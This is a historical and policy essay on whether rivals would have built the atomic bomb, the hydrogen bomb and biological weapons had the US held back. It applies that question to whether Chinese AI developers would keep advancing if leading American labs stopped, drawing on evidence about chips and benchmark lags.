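| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | June 1945 | About 1948 or 1949 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Possibly 1951 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
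| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |
| Actual test | | August 1949 |

The first two parts of the Franck forecast were accurate. Stalin began an emergency programme two weeks after Hiroshima and had his first bomb four years later. The third part underestimated the American lead, at least in number of weapons. Holloway says that in 1954 the Soviet stockpile was only about a tenth the size of the American one, and that Soviet leaders decided to match the American stockpile only after the Cuban missile crisis.

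Groves knew more secrets than almost anyone, yet his forecast of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was one of the worst. He was right that a shortage of uranium and damaged industry would slow the Soviet Union down. But he did not allow for a dictator who could put the bomb ahead of everything else in an exhausted economy, and he seems to have ignored Soviet spies. Gordin also notes that people kept predicting a Soviet bomb in "five years" as time passed, so the expected date kept getting later.

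All of these forecasts concern a country that would have an American bomb to copy, and the Franck Report predicted that the arms race would start when the United States demonstrated the bomb.

### Whether the United States was bound to build it

The United States was the strongest candidate to build the bomb because it had the most money, many of the best physicists and safety from bombing. Yet even its decision to build one may not have been inevitable. The historian Stanley Goldberg argued in a 1992 article, *Inventing a Climate of Opinion*, that the decision depended heavily on Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised American wartime science. In Goldberg's account, Bush deliberately built support for the bomb among scientists and officials who might otherwise have done little about it. Blank (2023) points out in *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* that Bush and his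 deputy, James Conant, ran the programme from mid-1940 to mid-1942, before Groves and Oppenheimer took charge.

The record from 1941 partly supports Goldberg. Although American scientists had attended the British meetings, an American review committee was still describing a bomb that used slow neutrons that May, which would not have worked well. The MAUD report then gave Bush a much stronger case, which he took to Roosevelt in October. Wellerstein argues that the American decision is the one that needs explaining, since the Germans looked at similar science and reasonably decided against the risk and expense. He writes that the Americans "barely pulled it off". A delay of a few months would have left them with no bomb to use in the war.

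But the project might still have gone ahead without Bush. Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, was also urging his colleagues to consider a fast-neutron bomb by July 1941, and the British report would have reached Washington anyway. Goldberg's argument is strongest on when the project began. Without someone as effective as Bush, the United States could easily have started a year later, and the war would then have ended before the bomb was ready.

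Britain was the other country that meant to build a bomb. Churchill approved the attempt in 1941, before Roosevelt committed to one, but Britain was under attack and could not spare anything like the resources the United States later used. Britain merged much of its work into the American project and tested its own bomb in 1952. Japan had capable physicists, and two of the world's 14 working cyclotrons in 1939, but it had no serious bomb programme during the war.

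The countries also influenced one another. Mark Walker finds it hard to imagine the Manhattan Project without reports of German research, or a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. The German project, which produced no bomb, thus helped cause the American project, which helped cause the Soviet one. The three were therefore not independent chances that someone would build the bomb.

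### Three ways history could have gone

"If the Americans hadn't built it" could mean that they never started, that they stopped when the German threat ended, or that they built the bomb but did not use it. The estimates below rely on how long the real projects took.

| What changes | Who builds first | When | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No American project during the war | Britain, the Soviet Union or the United States | Probably in the 1950s | High that nobody has a bomb by the end of the war, low about who is first |
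| The project stops in late 1944 | The United States if it restarts, otherwise probably the Soviet Union | A year or two after a restart, otherwise the early to mid-1950s | Moderate |
| The United States tests a bomb but doesn't use it | The United States, then the Soviet Union | July 1945, then 1949 to 1952 | Fairly high |

Preventing the American project requires only a small change to history. In the autumn of 1941, Bush's advisers could have concluded, as Heisenberg did, that a bomb would come too late for the war. Germany would have made the same decision, because fear of an American bomb played little part in it. Britain would have kept its plans but lacked the means to carry them out quickly.

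After the war, any of the three victors could have started a bomb program. No country has gone from decision to bomb faster than the United States, which took about three and a half years. The Soviet Union took four, with a stolen design and proof that it worked. A government that decided in 1946 without either advantage would probably have needed until at least 1951, and without Hiroshima it would have had less reason to decide so soon. But Stalin expected another great war within twenty or thirty years and was investing heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, so it is hard to believe he would have ignored the bomb indefinitely.

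Another country probably would have built the bomb, but perhaps five to fifteen years later. That is a long delay in politics. Stalin died in March 1953, so a different Soviet leader might have faced the first bomb.

To stop the project in late 1944, Roosevelt would have had to give up a nearly finished weapon in the middle of a war with Japan. Rotblat himself did not expect Groves to close the project when Germany lost. By Levy's standard this is a large change, because the people in charge would have needed quite different aims.

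A counterfactual in which the United States halts its project must also include what it had already built and learned. The first large plutonium reactor had started up in September 1944, the uranium plants stood at Oak Ridge, and thousands of people knew how to run them. A later president who feared Stalin could have restarted the work and finished quickly. The United States might therefore still have built the bomb itself, which makes a halt look more like a postponement.

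The Soviet Union would have learned of the halt from its spies, but they could have stolen only an untested design. Moscow might have tried to get ahead, or it might have concluded that the Americans had found the bomb impractical. In May 1945 it was asking for only 400 more people, so it seems more likely that it would have kept its programme small at first. If it had later sped up, the most probable cause would have been an American restart.

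If the United States had built the bomb but not used it, the Soviet Union would still have had much to react to. Its agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July, and at the Potsdam conference Truman told Stalin about a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants later recalled Stalin saying that he would have to speed up his own project. His spies could also still have supplied the American design.

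Hiroshima still made a difference. Holloway thinks the attack shocked Stalin even though he knew about the bomb. Stalin ordered an emergency programme only afterwards. But the conversation at Potsdam took place two weeks before Hiroshima, so there was little time to see what it alone would have led him to do. Without the attack, he might have moved more slowly for a year or two, especially if the Americans had kept the test secret and never published the Smyth Report.

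Stalin would almost certainly not have stopped the Soviet bomb project. The physicist Niels Bohr had hoped that telling Stalin about the American bomb early could lead the two countries to treat the weapon as a common danger. Holloway was sympathetic to that hope when he began his research, but he came to believe that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, although more openness might have made relations less hostile. By July 1945 it was very likely that the Soviet Union would build a bomb. It had been much less certain four years earlier, and the American decision to build one had done a great deal to make it more likely.

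## Whether rivals answer restraint with restraint

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the American government considered building a weapon about a thousand times as powerful. This was the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, which uses an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse. President Truman's scientific advisers urged him to hold back, but he refused. Twenty years later, President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Historians can therefore study how the Soviet Union responded to Nixon's restraint, but they can only estimate how it would have responded if Truman had held back.

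### The advice of October 1949

On 5 October 1949, Lewis Strauss proposed an intensive effort on the Super. He was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The physicist Edward Teller had been promoting the idea for years. The commission asked its nine scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for advice, and eight of them met at the end of the month.

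In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted more uranium and plutonium, atomic bombs for battlefield use, and research on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion makes a fission bomb more efficient. It gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years if the United States made a concerted effort, but none of its members endorsed that effort.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" because its power had no upper limit, and that the United States could set an example that limited war by renouncing it. They answered the objection that the Soviet Union would build it anyway by arguing that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from developing one. If the Soviets used theirs, the six added, the United States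 could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They therefore hoped for Soviet restraint but did not think American security depended on it.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" but made American renunciation conditional on the Soviet response. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. Their proposal resembles a conditional pause, and it required much less trust than the majority's.

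### Truman's question

The commissioners split three to two against the Super. McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, described what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman appointed Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. Meanwhile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". Acheson could not see why an American example would influence Stalin. Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect it would.

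The three men met Truman on 31 January 1950 for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and everyone nodded. "We have no choice," he said. That day he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out programme. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes the chemist Harold Urey, who was also in favour of building the bomb. He was "very unhappy" about this but thought that deliberately losing the arms race would cost Americans their liberties.

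Truman asked only whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon, which is the first part of the replaceability claim. The Joint Chiefs assumed that the Soviet programme was independent of the American one. But the decision also depended on how long the Soviet Union would take and how much harm the United States would suffer if it started late.

The design Truman ordered, known as the Super, did not work. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, draw on a secret history Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Within months of Truman's decision, calculations showed that the Super would need enormous amounts of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and that the fusion would probably die out. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. Bethe thought they had reached it through "a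 series of accidents". If he was right, there was no reason to expect another country to find it quickly.

| Date | Event | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests Mike, its first true hydrogen bomb, an 80-ton device that no aircraft could carry | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | The United States tests King, a very large fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests the Layer Cake, a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion | 400 kilotons |
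| 1 March 1954 | The United States tests Bravo, a design that it could adapt for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first true hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

A megaton has the force of a million tons of TNT. The Layer Cake was a usable weapon, but its designers could not make it much more powerful at a reasonable cost. If it counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was nine months behind the United States; if not, it was three years behind.

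### York's alternative worlds

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the United States would have given up the Super but improved its fission bombs as the committee wanted. He also assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored this restraint and tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, as it did.

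American scientists would have detected the fusion in that test, and York thought the government would then have begun a crash programme with even wider support than the one in 1950. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test, and the same interval from August 1953 ends in the spring of 1956. York thought the work might have gone faster because computers had improved greatly and experiments on boosted bombs would have continued. He therefore expected an American hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

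His two main scenarios differ only in when the Soviet Union succeeds:

| World | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb | Danger to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | November 1952 | November 1955 | |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | Little, since it keeps a substantial lead |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Little, since the two are about level and it has more atomic bombs |

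In the alternative history York thought most probable, restraint delays the American hydrogen bomb by about three years and the Soviet one by two or three. He expected the Soviet delay because, without the American Mike test, Soviet scientists would not have seen that a much better design existed, or had whatever clues to it the fallout might have provided.

In the worst plausible world, the United States would have tested its hydrogen bomb at most about five months after the Soviet Union. York considered this gap meaningless, because a country typically needs several years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal, and the United States could produce weapons faster. The United States would also have had King, which was somewhat more powerful than the Layer Cake, and its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs.

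York also thought that if neither country had found the key idea until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, those leaders might have agreed to stop. He put the chance of this well below even, but thought the benefit would have justified a small risk.

York's counterfactual follows the historians' rules fairly well. The government's own advisers recommended the change he makes, and three of the five commissioners supported it. He also assumes the rival won't cooperate, which makes his case harder to prove. His weakest assumption about the United States is that it would have responded quickly and well to the Soviet test.

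### Sakharov's objection

Andrei Sakharov, who invented the Layer Cake and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, rejected the committee's hopes. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, from building the hydrogen bomb. He thought they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and stupidity. Either way, they would have guarded against a trap and exploited the Americans' mistake as soon as they could.

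Sakharov knew the programme from inside and had no reason to flatter the Soviet government. But in 1950 he was a 28-year-old physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, so his view of how Stalin would have responded to American restraint was an informed opinion about Stalin's character, not a report of what Stalin said. David Holloway similarly judged that Stalin would have wanted his own atomic bomb whatever the Americans did.

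Sakharov's view is a strong argument against expecting Stalin to follow an American example. It weakens York's argument much less, because York had already assumed that Stalin would go ahead. To show that restraint was dangerous, a critic would also have to explain how Stalin could have exploited a lead of a few months over a country with many more atomic bombs.

Soviet records suggest that Stalin's government was less single-minded than Sakharov believed, at least about timing. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that the first proposals for organising Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb were ready by mid-1949, but that the country's leaders put off any new decision until Truman's announcement. They discussed the subject within four days of it, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered the bomb's development. Bundy, who wrote before these records were available, had found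 no sign of Soviet hesitation.

An earlier step was also a reaction to the United States. In 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of American ideas for the bomb. According to the historian Gennady Gorelik's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* in Scientific American, Soviet leaders took the detail as proof of an intensive American effort, which did not exist, and set up a second team of theorists. Sakharov was on it, and within a few months he invented the Layer Cake.

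So the American programme did influence the Soviet one. But by January 1950 the Soviet Union already had a promising design, two groups of excellent physicists and a plan awaiting approval. Truman's announcement probably hastened a decision that Stalin would have made anyway. York may have been too pessimistic in assuming that the Soviet Union would still have tested the Layer Cake in August 1953 without the announcement.

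### Whether American tests helped the Soviet design

York's most probable world also depends on what Soviet scientists learned from Mike. An atmospheric test spreads radioactive debris around the world, and a rival can collect and analyse it. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush worried before the test that this would help the Soviet Union. Bethe later told Hirsch and Mathews that Mike's debris could "definitely" have helped, because it showed that the fuel had been highly compressed. He thought Soviet scientists would have needed about three years to use the information. Hirsch and Mathews also found that Britain had learned the key to the design from debris from the Soviet Union's 1955 test.

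In *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, the Swedish scientist De Geer (1991) doubted that evidence of compression was enough to reveal the bomb's design. Scientists outside the weapons programmes could have worked out the compression by 1962, yet the design stayed secret for years. He argued that debris could also reveal that the bomb's two parts had been physically separate, and that analysing debris probably helped the hydrogen bomb spread to other countries.

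These arguments are about what a capable laboratory could have learned. Carson Mark, who succeeded Bethe at Los Alamos, doubted that the Soviet Union could have deduced Mike's construction from its debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. A secret Soviet report, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), gives stronger evidence that the Soviet Union didn't do so. It describes the first systematic Soviet study of American debris, which began only in March 1954. Soviet scientists had picked up only a faint trace of debris from Mike, months after the explosion.

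Soviet scientists had trouble detecting fallout from American tests even in 1954. Aircraft looking for debris from Bravo found no increase in radioactivity over the Soviet Union before 20 March, and the concentrations they eventually measured were about a hundred times lower than expected. Goncharov dates the Soviet discovery of the key idea to March and April. Mark Kramer, a historian at Harvard, has suggested that Bravo's fallout helped, but these dates leave very little time to collect samples, analyse them and draw the right conclusion.

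*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) adds that Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle even after developing their own. Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?* (2009) reports that Holloway also rejected the theory about Mike's debris and was persuaded that the Soviets had worked out the design themselves.

The origin of the idea is still uncertain. Gorelik thinks Sakharov found it independently. Goncharov thinks the Bravo test led the physicists back to a clue in Fuchs's 1948 report, and the American weapons designer Thomas Reed suspects a second spy. Gorelik points out that no document proves any of these explanations.

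The American tests could have helped the Soviet programme simply by showing that a better bomb was possible. A month after Mike, Beria told his scientists to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake. According to Goncharov, Bravo convinced the Soviet scientists that the Americans had an effective design, which could not be either of the two that the Soviet Union had been pursuing. Gorelik replies that nothing from 1954 shows anyone in the programme reasoning this way.

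In any case, the Soviet scientists were already close. Sakharov had suggested using an atomic bomb to compress the Layer Cake in January 1949. In January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, he and Yakov Zeldovich sketched a bomb with two separate parts. They had not yet realised that radiation could do the compressing. They would probably have worked this out without Bravo, though perhaps later.

York's estimate of 1957 or 1958 is therefore less secure than it seemed in 1975, and his worst plausible world deserves more weight than he gave it. American restraint might then have delayed the Soviet Union only slightly. But York's conclusion about the danger still holds, because he had calculated it for the case in which the Soviet Union lost no time.

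### The test ban that nobody offered

Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it ignored politics. He wrote that the political damage would have been severe if a president had renounced the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had then appeared to build one. He considered Truman's decision right, given the evidence Truman had.

Bundy complained that Truman heard only two options, to renounce the weapon or to build it as fast as possible. He thought the United States could have developed Fermi and Rabi's suggestion and proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. Both countries could have continued theoretical work, but neither could have been sure that a design worked without testing it. A large test would have sent debris across borders, where the other side could detect it, so the ban would not have needed inspectors on Soviet territory, whom Stalin would never have allowed.

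The events of 1953 support Bundy on detection. Within a month of the Layer Cake test, an American panel had established from the fallout that the test involved a substantial fusion reaction, according to Wellerstein and Geist. But negotiators would have had trouble deciding what to ban. The committee wanted the United States to test boosted bombs, which also use fusion, and the Soviet Union could have called the Layer Cake a boosted bomb. Bethe later described it as "a big boosted fission weapon".

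Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea, and Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. Secrecy limited the debate to a few people, and Truman wanted to decide before the public joined it. In early 1952 Bush urged Acheson to prevent the first test, but the programme already had too much support. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. An offer would at least have tested the belief that he would refuse. If he had accepted and then cheated, the United States would have been in roughly the position York described.

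### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would destroy its stocks, never use such weapons and limit its research to defence. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins. He made neither decision conditional on what the Soviet Union did.

A government review had found little reason to keep biological weapons. They acted slowly, depended on the weather and could harm the side that used them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled that when he asked about keeping some germs as a deterrent, Nixon replied that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The United States also had the world's strongest conventional and nuclear forces, so it had little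 to gain from research that could teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

Nixon gave up weapons that worked, although the United States did not need them. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread disease across very large areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have preferred to keep the option of using the weapons.

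At first the Soviet Union seemed to follow. In 1971 it dropped its demand that any treaty cover chemical weapons as well. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all signed. The convention has no inspection system. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

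In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership secretly approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

### Why the Soviet Union went on

The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so American restraint did not create it. Its laboratories and military sponsors had their own reasons to keep it going. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov also persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering, which was new, could produce better weapons, and this brought money to a field of biology that had suffered badly under Stalin. These motives would have existed whatever Nixon did.

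Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, wrote in his 1999 memoir that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were merely hiding their work better. This belief suited people whose careers depended on an American threat. But they had little opportunity to check it, and their own government was doing what they suspected the Americans of doing.

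The United States had given the Soviet Union some reason for suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to pass the Soviet military false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme. A similar operation had passed on misleading information about nerve gas, apparently to make the Soviet Union waste money on dead ends. If Soviet leaders believed the reports about biological weapons, American intelligence was undermining the restraint that another part of its government had announced.

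It is hard to tell how much the deception mattered. No Soviet document released so far shows that the men who approved the expansion relied on the false reports, and they had enough other reasons to approve it. Some of those reasons were specific to the Soviet Union, whose leaders could hide a huge programme from their own public. The deception probably reassured people who already wanted to continue, rather than changing the decision.

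The United States did not fully obey its own order either. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that it should have destroyed. The amount was too small to matter militarily, but a suspicious Soviet officer could have taken it as confirmation that the United States was cheating.

### Whether the United States was worse off

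Biological weapons come close to a real test of the replaceability claim. The United States, the leader, stopped and the Soviet Union carried on, as builders predict. Yet it is hard to see how an American arsenal would have helped. It would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. The defences against disease are vaccines, drugs and early detection, and Nixon's order allowed research on all of them. An American arsenal would also have added little deterrence to thousands of nuclear weapons.

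The United States suffered more from not knowing what the Soviet Union was doing, because it could not prepare properly. By renouncing its own weapons first, it may also have lost a chance to bargain for inspections, though the Soviet Union was then refusing almost every kind of inspection. The Soviet programme did its clearest harm at home, where anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people.

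If Nixon had kept the American programme, Soviet officials would have had a genuine reason to expand theirs, and laboratories in both countries could have had accidents. There might also have been no convention. The convention did not stop Iraq or South Africa from running secret programmes, but it forced countries that wanted biological weapons to hide them. The United States was probably no worse off for stopping, and may have been safer, although the Soviet Union did not respond with restraint.

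### Verification, military value and the cost of being wrong

A country could not test a hydrogen bomb without alerting its rival. Biological weapons were much easier to hide, because they can be made in the same kinds of laboratory and factory as vaccines. When people died at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for more than a decade about whether that was true. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation of the convention.

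So the United States was wrong about its rival for well over a decade when it actually showed restraint. In York's worst plausible world, it would have been wrong for less than four years, until the Layer Cake test. Neither mistake threatened its survival, because it could deter an attack with the nuclear weapons it already had. Both the advisers of 1949 and Nixon relied on this point.

Szilard and Einstein had no such substitute in 1939, when no American weapon could have countered a German atomic bomb. A wrong guess about a rival would also have been more dangerous in 1949 if one successful test had immediately given the Soviet Union a large arsenal. York's argument for restraint depends on the years between a first test and a usable force, when a country that had held back could still catch up.

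## Whether others would build advanced AI if the leaders stopped

When Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, he had one rival to think about. A leading American AI company has several rivals at home and many more in China. If one company stopped, others would certainly continue. It is much harder to say how fast the remaining companies would advance if all the leaders stopped, because they have always been able to learn from the leaders.

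### What carries over from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear weapons early on. AI is also software, which people can copy and inspectors can't easily find, and it is improving unusually fast. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, since it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

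*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a dangerous model, with an American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval. But the harm from a released model comes later, through the people who use it. Gibbons quotes two writers who say that nuclear history has nothing like the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

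The historian Adam Tooze argues in Caixin's *No, the AI Race Is Not a Modern “Manhattan Project”* (2026) that AI is unprecedented because it has such large geopolitical effects yet grew out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he warns that people tend to pick historical comparisons with reassuring endings, such as an arms race that the world survived.

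These differences make one AI company easier to replace than the Manhattan Project was. In 1944 no other organisation had the factories to finish an atomic bomb. If an AI company stopped, its customers could switch to a competitor the same day, and the competitor could spend the added revenue on chips and on hiring the company's engineers. But companies care more about cost than Stalin did when he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. A company may prefer to follow if it can't earn back the cost of being first.

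Other lessons from the nuclear case apply better to AI. A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet bomb project, much as a shortage of advanced chips now slows Chinese AI. Soviet scientists also benefited from stolen secrets and from proof that the bomb worked. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz discusses, concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind. Chips are only a rough equivalent of uranium, though. They are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and once a developer releases a trained model, others can use it without repeating the training.

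### Who has the means

The United States has three companies at the frontier, while China has a changing group of dozens of strong developers, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). In July 2026 one of the Chinese developers, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12.

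Chinese developers can build models close to the best American ones. Whether they could go further alone depends heavily on chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says China has the talent, energy and data to compete, but a "large and growing deficit in computing power". David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main chip designer, and thinks they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The consultant Paul Triolo said in a report by Egypt Independent that Chinese developers also can't get enough of the weaker chips, because American restrictions limit Chinese factories' output.

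Training one strong model may take less computing power than outsiders have assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, speculatively estimates that the Chinese company Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be about seven times as large, which doesn't seem out of reach for China.

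But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company repeating a known result can skip most of the failed experiments that a company exploring new ideas has to run. The chip shortage would therefore slow Chinese developers more if they had nobody to follow.

### What China's government and companies want

China's government wants strong AI, but it isn't clear that it wants to be first to build AGI. Kyle Chan's testimony, published by Brookings, describes national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, medicine, science, education and public services. Chan adds that the military and security agencies have long wanted AI too. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, finds that the US and China have different strategies, and argues that China's open models strengthen its industry.

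CNAS is more alarmed, writing that the Communist Party sees AI as central to its competition with the United States and is using every means to strengthen its AI. The two views are compatible, because a government can hope to win that competition by putting good AI into its factories and armed forces.

China's decisions about American chips are better evidence of its intentions than its published plans, because it had to give something up to make them. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that Beijing issued a directive in January 2026 to block imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, and that officials told companies not to buy it unless they had to. In April, the American commerce secretary said that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. Egypt Independent reports, however, that DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent received conditional approval to buy some.

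A government determined to build AGI first would probably have bought every chip it could. China seems to have accepted slower progress for the sake of its own chip industry. But this doesn't show that it will never race. The Soviet Union built only a few of its first ICBMs because it was waiting for better ones, and a few years later it had hundreds.

The evidence on Chinese companies is also mixed. DW reports that American chip restrictions led them to concentrate on open models using "good enough" technology. Such companies have shown that they will follow the leaders, but not that they would pay to go first. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Commitments this large suggest that these companies may not be content to follow. American companies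 can still spend far more. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts American private investment at $285.9 billion.

Even good evidence that China isn't racing would not refute the replaceability claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as developing AI mainly to get AGI before anyone else. A Chinese company could replace an American one without racing, by improving its products for ordinary commercial reasons, though it would probably take longer.

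### How far behind the followers are

Several groups have measured the lag, and their estimates depend on what they compare. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 until about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier on this index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had been four months behind on average since January 2026.

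The leading American companies are closer together. In Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026, the best OpenAI model had 159 points, Google's had 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the other three were two to four months behind OpenAI. The margins of error overlap, so even the order is uncertain.

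*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed without Moonshot releasing a better model.

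| Follower | Measure | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic and Meta, spring 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, at 14 points a year | 2 to 4 months |
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, 2026 | Epoch's index of cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
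| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days |

Barry's result for GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, suggests that followers may be further behind in some dangerous abilities than in general ones.

News reports often give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage rather than in months, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global reports a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent. In spring 2026, Moonshot's best model scored only 5 percent below OpenAI's on Epoch's index, but a closed model had passed Moonshot's score five months before Moonshot released its model.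 The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of benchmarks gives a misleading history of the gap.

All these measures cover only released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lags could be longer. The lags could also grow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and American efforts to stop companies from copying American models.

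### How fast a follower would go alone

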